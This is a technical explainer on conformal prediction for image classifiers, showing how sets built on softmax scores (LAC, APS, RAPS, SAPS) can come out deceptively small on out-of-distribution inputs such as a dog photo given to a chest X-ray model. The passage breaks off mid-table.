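# Conformal prediction on out-of-distribution inputs: why sets built on softmax scores can come out small, and how to guard against it

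## Prediction sets, softmax scores and unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a classifier's output into a set of labels. The user picks a probability, say 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the true label at least that often, provided that new inputs resemble the labelled examples used to calibrate it. The number of labels in a set is a measure of uncertainty, and a larger set suggests a harder case. This is useful in medicine, where a doctor has to rule out dangerous diagnoses as well as know the most likely one, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*. A set that contains the true diagnosis with a known probability helps with both.

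Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into four classes (normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer), and a conformal step turns its scores into prediction sets. Someone uploads a photograph of a dog by mistake. The classifier has no output for "this is not an X-ray", so it divides its probability among the four classes as it would for any image. It happens to assign 97% to tuberculosis, and the conformal step returns the set {tuberculosis}. A radiologist who has learned that one-label sets indicate clear cases will take this for a clear case.

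The dog example is invented, but milder versions can occur in hospitals. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff can mix up labels when one patient has X-rays of several body parts, so that a lung model receives an X-ray of a knee. Wollek and colleagues tested CheXnet, a common benchmark model for chest X-rays, on radiographs of hands, arms and other body parts, and on ordinary photographs. Without a separate detector, it discarded none of them. A confident false finding on such an image can move the wrong patient up the reading queue, ahead of someone with a collapsed lung. The comparison with the dog example is loose, because the experiment did not involve conformal sets and CheXnet scores each disease separately instead of dividing one total among them. Wollek and colleagues also think stray photographs are unlikely in a radiology department,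 so the mislabelled knee X-ray is the more realistic case.

### From logits to a prediction set

A neural network with $K$ classes finishes its computation with $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. They can have any size and either sign. The softmax function rescales them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

People usually read this softmax output as class probabilities. For the dog, logits of 6 for tuberculosis, 2 for pneumonia, 1 for normal and 0 for lung cancer would give 0.973, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. The four numbers sum to one for a dog just as they do for a lung, because the formula has no term for "none of these". (Why a network should produce such lopsided logits on a picture unlike anything in its training data is a question about how networks learn, and the conformal step plays no part in it.)

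Conformal prediction does not take the softmax output at face value. It checks the numbers against labelled examples that the network never saw in training. The user supplies a miscoverage level $\alpha$, which is the share of sets that may miss the true label, and a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, which is a number for how badly label $y$ fits input $x$. A low score means a good fit. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It runs as follows:

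1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples, and train the classifier on the training set only.
2. For every calibration example, compute the score of its true label, $s_i = s(x_i, y_i)$.
3. Sort the $n$ scores in increasing order and take the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat{q}$ to infinity.
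4. For a new input $x$, compute the score of every possible label and return those that pass: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\}$.

With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. A plain 90% quantile would be the 900th; the extra position corrects for the finite size of the calibration set. The resulting sets satisfy

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

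where the upper bound also requires that no two scores tie. For 1,000 examples, coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) therefore averages between 90% and 90.1%.

This result assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are images sampled at random without replacement from a finite archive. Under this assumption, if no scores tie, the score of the new example's true label is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks when it is ranked together with the $n$ calibration scores. The set includes the true label exactly when that rank is $k$ or lower, which happens with probability $k/(n+1)$. Since $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, this probability is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(n+1)$.

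The argument holds even if the classifier is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. Such sets are valid but useless, because they don't depend on the input. The argument does, however, require the new example to come from the same source as the calibration examples. The dog photograph did not come from the X-ray archive, so its rank need not be uniform. In fact, none of the four labels is correct for it, so it has no true-label score to rank.

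### Four scores built on the softmax output

The simplest nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the label:

$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$$

It is called LAC, for "least ambiguous" classifier, after Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. The set then holds every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If calibration on chest X-rays produced a threshold of 0.4, a label would need a probability of at least 0.6 to be included, and for the dog only tuberculosis reaches that. Sadinle and colleagues proved that when the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule with the same coverage has a smaller average set. That is a strong argument for LAC on familiar data, but Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) object in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that LAC applies the same cutoff whether one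 label has nearly all the probability or many labels share it, which often leaves the hard inputs with too little coverage.

Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets or APS, looks at all the labels that rank above the candidate. Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and let $r$ be the rank of label $y$. Without randomisation, the score is the running total down to and including $y$:

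$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} p_{(i)}(x)$$

If softmax probabilities were exactly right, one could build a set that contains the true label 90% of the time by adding labels, most probable first, until their total probability reached 90%. Real softmax probabilities are inexact, so calibration adjusts that threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues give the example of a classifier that needs a total of 93% for its sets to contain the true label 90% of the time.

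The randomised form counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{r-1} p_{(i)}(x) + u\, p_{(r)}(x)$$

Adding a whole label makes the total probability jump, and the random fraction $u$ smooths out these jumps so that coverage does not overshoot. It also changes which sets can occur. Romano and colleagues work through an input with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5. The top label's score is $0.6u$, which is within the threshold five times out of six; otherwise the set is empty. Without randomisation, the top label's score is 0.6, so the plain rule would always return an empty set for this input. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by always including the label at which the running total reaches the threshold, so their version returns the top label. This variant can never return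 an empty set, which would be the best available answer if an X-ray classifier were given a picture of a dog.

Two later scores modify APS because the small probabilities far down the list are mostly noise, and summing them lets many unlikely labels into the set. RAPS, a regularised version of APS (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2020), adds a penalty $\lambda \cdot \max(0,\, r - k_{\text{reg}})$ to the APS score of a label of rank $r$, which makes labels ranked below position $k_{\text{reg}}$ harder to include. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAPS, which keeps only the largest probability $p_{(1)}$ and replaces the others with fixed steps. The top label scores $u\,p_{(1)}$, and a label of rank $r \ge 2$ scores $p_{(1)} + (r-2+u)\lambda$.

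The amendments work well by their intended standard. Huang and colleagues tested twelve classifiers on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Across those classifiers, the average set at 90% coverage contained 20.95 labels with APS, 3.29 with RAPS and 2.98 with SAPS. But the test images came from the same collection as the calibration images, and in that setting a smaller set at the same coverage has no downside.

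All four scores depend only on the softmax output and, in three of them, a random number. Two inputs with the same softmax output therefore get the same set, apart from differences due to the random number, even if one is a typical lung image and the other is a picture of a dog. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, warn of "deceptively small sets" on ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs that receive a high softmax probability.

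### Coverage is an average

An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different one. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over ID inputs, not for any particular image. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, A and B, who make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, they satisfy a 90% coverage guarantee even though they fail for everyone in group B.

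The choice of score affects which inputs get sets that omit the true label. According to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), LAC tends to favour easy examples, while APS usually spreads coverage more evenly. But no score can remove the problem. Sadinle and colleagues cite a result that, for continuous inputs, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each individual input, whatever the distribution, would have to return every label every time.

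The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital calibrates only once, and Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 examples its long-run coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%.

So a radiologist who reads {tuberculosis} as "90% likely to be tuberculosis" is making a mistake even on a proper chest X-ray, and the 90% doesn't apply to the dog image. Routine coverage checks would reveal little of this problem. If 10 images in every 1,000 are OOD and all ten get wrong sets, while coverage on the other 990 stays at 90%, overall coverage drops from 90% to 89.1%, which is well within the ordinary variation from one calibration set to the next.

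### Known classes in new forms, and inputs of no known class

Only some OOD inputs have a correct label among the classifier's classes. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) includes side views and X-rays of children as OOD inputs for a classifier of frontal chest X-rays. If a child has pneumonia, the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes, so a prediction set can contain it. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. Coverage can still be measured on such images. It may fall below 90%, and one can try to bring it back up.

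Other images in the benchmark had no correct label among the classifier's classes, which is usually called semantic shift. These included photographs and X-rays of limbs, as well as frontal chest X-rays of four conditions, such as a collapsed lung, that Cao and colleagues had deliberately left out of the classes. Semantic shift depends on the label rather than on how the image looks. A chest X-ray with an unlisted disease may be hard to tell from the calibration images, while a side view looks quite different from them and still has a correct label.

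Inputs of no known class are the main case here because they break the method most completely. For the dog, every set except the empty one is wrong, whether it is {tuberculosis}, {tuberculosis, pneumonia} or all four labels. No set can contain a correct label, so coverage is zero whatever the method does and cannot distinguish a good method from a bad one. Akhavan Attar and colleagues therefore drop coverage as a measure in this setting and look at set size instead. They accept an empty set or an unusually large one, because either gives the user a reason to look at the image again. They want sets of one or two labels to be rare.

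## Why classifiers give confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs

In the dog example, tuberculosis received 97% of the probability because its logit was 4 points above the next one. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. A network can therefore give every class a low logit on an unfamiliar image, and the output will still look confident if one logit is clearly higher than the rest.

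### What softmax discards

Add the same constant $c$ to every logit. The numerator and every term of the denominator are then multiplied by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_y+c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_y}}{e^c \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_y(x)$$

Suppose a classifier with five classes produces the logits (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) for one input and (3, -2, -2, -2, -2) for another. The second list is the first with 7 subtracted from each entry, so softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, with $1/(1+4e^{-5})$, or about 0.974, for the top class. The four nonconformity scores therefore treat the two inputs alike.

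The logits themselves still differ, and one number is enough to show it. The log of the summed exponentials is about 10.03 for the first input and 3.03 for the second. Free energy, a term from physics, is minus that quantity:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The log-sum-exp is always slightly above the largest logit, so free energy is low when at least one logit is large and high when none is. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show that the log of softmax confidence (the top class's probability) equals the largest logit plus the free energy. In the example, that is 10 - 10.03 for one input and 3 - 3.03 for the other. Both come to about -0.027 because the difference in the logits' overall level cancels.

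Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 image had a confidence of 1.0, and a photograph of a house number from another collection, SVHN, had 0.99. Their negative free energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Akhavan Attar and colleagues give a similar pair from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.998, and the negative free energies 32.49 and 14.08. But both of these images came from CIFAR-100. The second was a hard image that the network misclassified, ranking the true label 27th, so a weak response can also mean a difficult familiar image. (Akhavan Attar and colleagues use free energy to reweight nonconformity scores.)

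Liu and colleagues also tested six unfamiliar image collections, which provide stronger evidence than hand-picked pairs. For each score, they set a cutoff that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images passed when they used softmax confidence and 33% when they used free energy. Free energy clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, but far from completely. Training doesn't guarantee a clean separation, because the usual objective, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax output and so doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to lower the free energy of familiar images.

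### A probability among the known classes

A classifier with exactly correct probabilities would have a version of this problem too. It estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{k} p(x \mid k)\, p(k)$$

Here $p(x \mid y)$ measures how likely class $y$ is to produce the input $x$, and $p(x)$ measures how likely the input is overall. Dividing by $p(x)$ makes the label probabilities sum to one, but it also removes any sign that the input was improbable under every class.

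Suppose a blood test averages 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the groups are equally large. The correct probability of sickness is 62% for a reading of 1 and 99.99% for a reading of 10. A reading of 10 is nine standard deviations above the average for sick patients, so a broken device is a far better explanation, but the formula compares only "healthy" with "sick". The probability is high because a reading of 10, though extremely rare in sick patients, is about 13,000 times rarer in healthy ones.

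Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, make this argument against conformal methods built on $p(y \mid x)$, and build their own sets from $p(x \mid y)$ instead. They illustrate it with two standard classifiers trained to tell three species of iris apart by two measurements. Both classifiers drew sensible boundaries where there was data, but in the empty regions they gave very different answers, each with a probability near one. The argument shows that a classifier can be nearly certain about an outlier without violating the rules of probability. How often a trained network does this depends on how its logits behave away from the training data.

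### What happens to the logits far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU variant, convolutional and residual layers, and average or max pooling. All these networks are piecewise affine, meaning that they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within region $l$ the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $V^l x + a^l$.

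The theorem requires that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Two identical rows would mean that two logits change in exactly the same way throughout a region. If the condition holds, then for almost every input $x$, the network's top class probability on the scaled input $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

The proof follows a ray from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't enter it again, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them for good. From there on, each logit is a straight line in $\alpha$:

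$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of that region's matrix. Except for a negligible set of directions in which the top slopes tie, one line is steeper than all the others. Its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns the lead into probability exponentially fast. With five classes, a lead of 5 over each of the others gives 0.974 and a lead of 10 gives 0.9998.

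A classifier with a softmax output can instead become uncertain far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

The theorem needs an unbounded input space, but pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After they clipped the values back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on each of the four datasets. But these images are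 unusual, because scaling by 8.1 and clipping leaves about seven in eight pixel values at the maximum, which makes the pictures mostly white.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that magnification is an obvious way to make outliers in a two-dimensional diagram but an odd one for images, and they ask whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD at all. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem as a general account of unfamiliar photographs. However, ordinary mistakes can still magnify inputs. Many systems divide pixel values by 255 before passing an image to the network, and a program that skips this step gives the network inputs that are 255 times too large.

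### Why temperature scaling doesn't cure it

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$ before applying softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit the labels on held-out ID data, and for an overconfident network it is above 1. With $T = 2$, the top probability falls from 0.974 to 0.753 for both (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) and (3, -2, -2, -2, -2). Division changes the size of the gaps between logits, but their common level still cancels, so the two inputs get the same probabilities for any $T$. The theorem also still applies, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by a fixed number.

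The data used to choose $T$ also don't show how the network behaves on inputs unlike them. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023) scored inputs by how atypical they were, meaning how low their estimated density was even under the best-fitting class. They grouped inputs by this score, fitted a separate temperature to each group, and found that more atypical groups needed larger temperatures. A single temperature is a compromise weighted towards typical inputs, because they are the most common.

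They also compared confidence with accuracy on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Within one band of confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for the most typical fifth of images and 35 for the most atypical fifth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proved that logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network, also becomes more overconfident as inputs become more atypical, even when the data follow its assumptions. The proof requires conditions on the sample size and signal strength.

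### Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues did not find that networks are confident on nearly all unfamiliar inputs, although the argument so far suggests they should be. They trained ordinary networks on four image collections and measured each network's average confidence on its own test images, on other image collections, and on "adversarial noise", which is noise that a search procedure has altered to raise the confidence. The last column gives the share of images from the other collections that scored above a confidence cutoff passed by 95% of the network's own test images.

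| Training data | Own test images | Other collections | Adversarial noise | Other images above cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 1.00 | 0.3–37% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 1.00 | 32–35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 1.00 | 67–78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 1.00 | 83–89% |

Average confidence was lower on every unfamiliar collection than on the network's own test images, but the overlap is large for the two CIFAR networks. The CIFAR-100 network was often unsure about its own test images, so its cutoff was low, and the 89% doesn't mean that it was nearly certain about the unfamiliar ones. The digits network's confidence depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image, averaging 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.49 on grey photographs of animals and vehicles.

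Pearce and colleagues try to explain why softmax confidence distinguishes OOD inputs from ID inputs as well as it does. They measure this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen ID input, where 50% is chance. Softmax confidence typically scores between 75% and 99%, and methods designed to do better usually add only 1 to 5 points.

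Their explanation starts from the last layer of the network. That layer receives a list of features $h$ and computes each logit by comparing $h$ with a weight vector $w_k$ for the class. Leaving out a small constant,

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\, \|h\| \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two. Training tends to give the weight vectors similar lengths and to spread them evenly, so that with four classes they point roughly to the corners of a tetrahedron. Features that don't point clearly towards one corner then produce logits of similar size. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the weights in less even arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three digits, accuracy stayed at about 99.5%, but confidence became much worse at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

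The earlier layers also matter, because they learn to respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes and to filter out the rest. An image without those features tends to produce a shorter $h$, an unusual combination of features, or both. A shorter $h$ has the same effect as a higher temperature, but only for that input. Halving its length turns the logits (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) into (5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), and the top probability drops to 0.753. As a test, Pearce and colleagues fed a digit classifier about 134 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable features of digits.

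Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more general pattern in image and text models across eight datasets. The more easily a separate classifier could tell new data from training data, the closer the network's outputs came, on average, to a constant, roughly the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data, such as 25% each for four equally common classes.

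Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism similar to the filtering described by Pearce and colleagues. Features of OOD inputs align less well with the later layers' weights and shrink as they pass through those layers, until the fixed constants added at each layer (the biases) dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining layers produced something close to the class shares. This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns magnified inputs. Magnification makes the features grow until the biases no longer matter, while an unfamiliar pattern of ordinary brightness usually makes them shrink.

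Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Adversarial images of digits produced larger features than normal ones and outputs further from the constant. In a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur moved the outputs towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Their study also concerns inputs that still have a correct answer, such as sketches of known objects, so it doesn't directly test a case like the dog.

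The noise example is a case of what Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap, where an unfamiliar input produces the features of a familiar one. They estimated how much this matters by training networks on each of five image collections and treating the other four as OOD. Confidence, measured by the spread of the whole softmax output, reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a density estimate on the final features reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to softmax, and the remaining 7.4 points to 100% to feature overlap. Free energy can't distinguish overlapping inputs, because two inputs with the same final features have the same logits.

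### Newer networks

Pearce and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Feature overlap nearly disappeared, and the average AUROC of the same confidence measure rose to 99.5%. The test was easier than most, though, because these five subjects have little in common.

Newer models also appear to keep their confidence closer to their accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current image models on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and on natural photographs that are hard to classify. As the shift became more severe, the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the current ones moved only slightly toward overconfidence. All of these images show known classes, so the result does not cover inputs from unknown classes.

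The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't apply to many newer networks either. Transformers contain layer normalisation, which rescales each input's features to a standard size, so magnifying the input has little effect on later layers and the logits stay within fixed bounds. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough for stability. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With five classes, if the bounds allow one logit to exceed each of the others by 10, the softmax confidence can reach 0.9998.

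Other recent results look similar to the older ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), softmax confidence detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.890 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.853, across fourteen models. Free energy did no better on the house numbers, scoring 0.889. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still have a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly OOD inputs.

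### When to expect high confidence

An input that lacks the distinguishing features of every class usually gets a less confident output than a familiar one. Most dog photographs given to an X-ray classifier lack these features, so the 97% in the example is possible but not typical. Some images still get highly confident outputs, and the average confidence over a collection can't be used to identify them.

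High confidence is more likely when an unfamiliar input shares features with one of the classes, as handwritten letters do with digits. This could plausibly happen with an X-ray showing a disease outside the classifier's four classes, since most of the image resembles the training images. High confidence is also more likely when the input's values are multiplied by a large factor, at least for ReLU networks without layer normalisation.

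Deliberate attacks are the worst case. In the 2026 tests on fourteen models, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence to 0.023, so an attacked image almost always had higher confidence than a clean one.

Class proportions in the training data also affect confidence. If 90% of the training X-rays were normal, an output that moves towards those proportions will approach 90% for "normal". An unfamiliar image can then get a confident label because it triggers almost no response in the network.

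## How the conformal step turns a confident output into a small set

Calibration fixes the threshold $\hat{q}$ before the X-ray classifier receives the dog photograph. The threshold depends only on the calibration X-rays, the chosen score and $\alpha$, so it stays the same for every new image. No later step measures how closely the photograph resembles the calibration images, so its unfamiliarity can affect the set only through the softmax output.

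With a LAC threshold of 0.7, a label needs a softmax probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. Tuberculosis scores $1 - 0.97 = 0.03$ for the dog, well under the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct diagnosis scored 0.7 or more on about a tenth of the calibration X-rays, so by this measure tuberculosis fits the dog better than the correct diagnosis fits those X-rays.

### Three stray images

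Suppose the classifier has gained a fifth class, fluid around the lung, and three stray images arrive. The dog photograph gets 97% for tuberculosis and 0.75% for each of the other labels. A blank exposure shows none of the features that separate the classes and gets 20% for each. A knee X-ray gets 45% for pneumonia, 40% for tuberculosis and 5% for each of the other three. The LAC cutoff is 0.3, as above, and APS without randomisation has a threshold of 0.92. (All these numbers are invented.)

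For the knee, the running totals are 0.45, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. Three of them are at most 0.92, so APS returns three labels. The table gives the number of labels for each image, with two variants of APS in the last columns.

| Image | Softmax output | LAC | APS | APS, top label always kept | APS, crossing label added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.97, then 0.0075 four times | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
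| Blank exposure | 0.20 five times | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knee | 0.45, 0.40, then 0.05 three times | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The dog's prediction set has at most one label in every column. With a LAC cutoff of 0.3, any image whose top probability is above 0.7 gets at most one label, because the remaining labels share less than 0.3. With APS, this happens whenever the top probability exceeds the threshold, because every later running total is larger.

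The two scores give opposite results for the blank exposure. LAC returns an empty set because no label reaches 0.3. APS returns four of the five labels because it takes that many to reach a large total probability. (The labels are tied, so which one it leaves out is arbitrary.) Although the network's output was the same, a radiologist would have to read the LAC result as "nothing fits" and the APS result as "almost anything fits".

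LAC can't return a very large set as a warning unless its cutoff is very low. With a cutoff of 0.3, a set can have at most three labels, because four probabilities of at least 0.3 would add up to more than 1. The set LAC returns for a flat output also depends on the number of classes. If the classifier had only three, a flat output would give each a probability of 0.33, and LAC would return all of them.

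### Two meanings of an empty set

A LAC set is empty when even the top label has too little probability, whereas a plain APS set is empty when the top label has so much that it exceeds the threshold by itself. The dog's APS set is empty because the network is so confident.

An empty LAC set is closer to what one would want for an unfamiliar image, but it can have other causes. Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to low required coverage, classes that are easy to tell apart, and anomalies that fit none of the classes. The first two can produce many empty sets on ordinary data. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) calibrated LAC to 90% coverage for a CIFAR-10 network that was right 94.6% of the time. The average set had 0.91 labels, so at least 9% of the sets must have been empty, even though all the images were familiar. The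 network was more accurate than the coverage target required, and LAC met the target by returning empty sets for the images with the least confident outputs.

A system that sent every empty LAC set to a radiologist would catch the blank exposure and some difficult X-rays but miss the dog. With plain APS, the same policy would catch the dog but miss the blank exposure, and it would also send the radiologist the real X-rays on which the network was most confident.

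### Randomisation and the top label

The random fraction $u$ in randomised APS lowers both the calibration scores and the scores of new images. Switching between the randomised and non-randomised forms therefore changes both the threshold and the sets, as *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a benchmark on graph data, points out. If the softmax probabilities were exactly right, the randomised scores of the true labels would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold for 90% coverage would be about 0.90.

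At that threshold, tuberculosis enters the dog's set when the random number $u$ satisfies $0.97u \le 0.90$. Randomisation therefore replaces the dog's empty set with a one-label set 93% of the time and leaves it empty the other 7%. The blank exposure gets four or five labels with equal probability, and the knee gets three.

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why one might randomize the set size. Suppose sets of $k$ labels would cover 91% of cases like the one at hand and sets of $k-1$ labels would cover 89%. Choosing between the two sizes with equal probability gives exactly 90% coverage. They add that whether to randomize matters little in practice, because at a given threshold the randomized and unrandomized sets differ by at most one label. That is reasonable for a set of twenty labels, but for the dog, one label determines whether the set is empty or {tuberculosis}.

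They also consider a perfect classifier, which gives the correct label a probability of 1. The ideal randomised procedure would return that label with probability $1-\alpha$ and the empty set with probability $\alpha$. At 90% coverage, one perfectly clear image in ten would get an empty set because of the randomisation alone.

Users find empty sets confusing, so many implementations never return them. The simplest rule puts the top label into any set that would otherwise be empty. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that this keeps the coverage guarantee but makes coverage higher than requested. The version of APS by Angelopoulos and Bates, in the last column of the table above, also enlarges sets that were not empty.

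The top-label rule does more harm under LAC. It would give the blank exposure one label, picked arbitrarily from five tied ones, and the radiologist could not tell this set from the one for the dog image or for a clear case. Sadinle and colleagues offer this kind of filling as a quick fix for empty sets, but where detecting ambiguous cases matters, they recommend gradually lowering the cutoffs until no set is empty. If the hospital lowered its single cutoff to 0.2, the blank exposure would get all five labels, which would at least be a visible sign of trouble, but the dog image would still get only one.

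### Scores designed to keep sets short

The blank exposure and the knee get long sets under APS, and RAPS and SAPS shorten them. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) uses a RAPS penalty that starts after rank $k_{\text{reg}} = 2$ and increases by $\lambda = 0.1$ per rank for transformer networks. With these settings, the blank exposure's scores become 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The penalties also raise some calibration scores, so suppose the threshold rises from 0.92 to 0.95. The blank exposure then gets three labels instead of four, and the knee gets two instead of three. The dog's set stays empty, or has one label if the top label is always kept.

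The effect is much larger when there are many classes. For a flat output over 1,000 classes, APS with a threshold of 0.92 returns 920 labels, a set large enough to show that the model is uncertain. RAPS with the settings above and a threshold of 1 returns 11 labels. The penalty alone rules out every label ranked 13th or lower for any image.

SAPS has a similar limit. Because it keeps only the top probability $p_{(1)}$, a label of rank $r \ge 2$ enters when

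$$r \;\le\; 2 - u + \frac{\hat{q} - p_{(1)}}{\lambda}$$

With a threshold of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, no set can have more than 11 labels. Apart from the effect of the random number, SAPS also produces sets of the same size for the knee's near-tie between two diagnoses and for an output of 0.45 followed by 0.1375 four times.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the softmax values in APS with a constant, so that only the order of the labels mattered. The average set for one ImageNet network, Inception, fell from 88.18 labels to 6.33. They proved that every set then has either $k$ or $k-1$ labels, where $k$ is the smallest number of top guesses that contains the true label often enough. The choice between the two sizes is random, so a set's size carries no information about the image. SAPS restores some of that information by keeping the top probability.

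Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the limit with ResNet-152 on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped by how far down the network ranked the true label. All the photographs were in-distribution, but the hard ones show how each score behaves when the network ranks the true label low. The table gives average set sizes at 90% coverage, with $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$ for RAPS.

| Rank of true label | Images | LAC | APS | RAPS, $\lambda = 0.01$ | RAPS, $\lambda = 1$ |
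|---|---|---|---|---|---|
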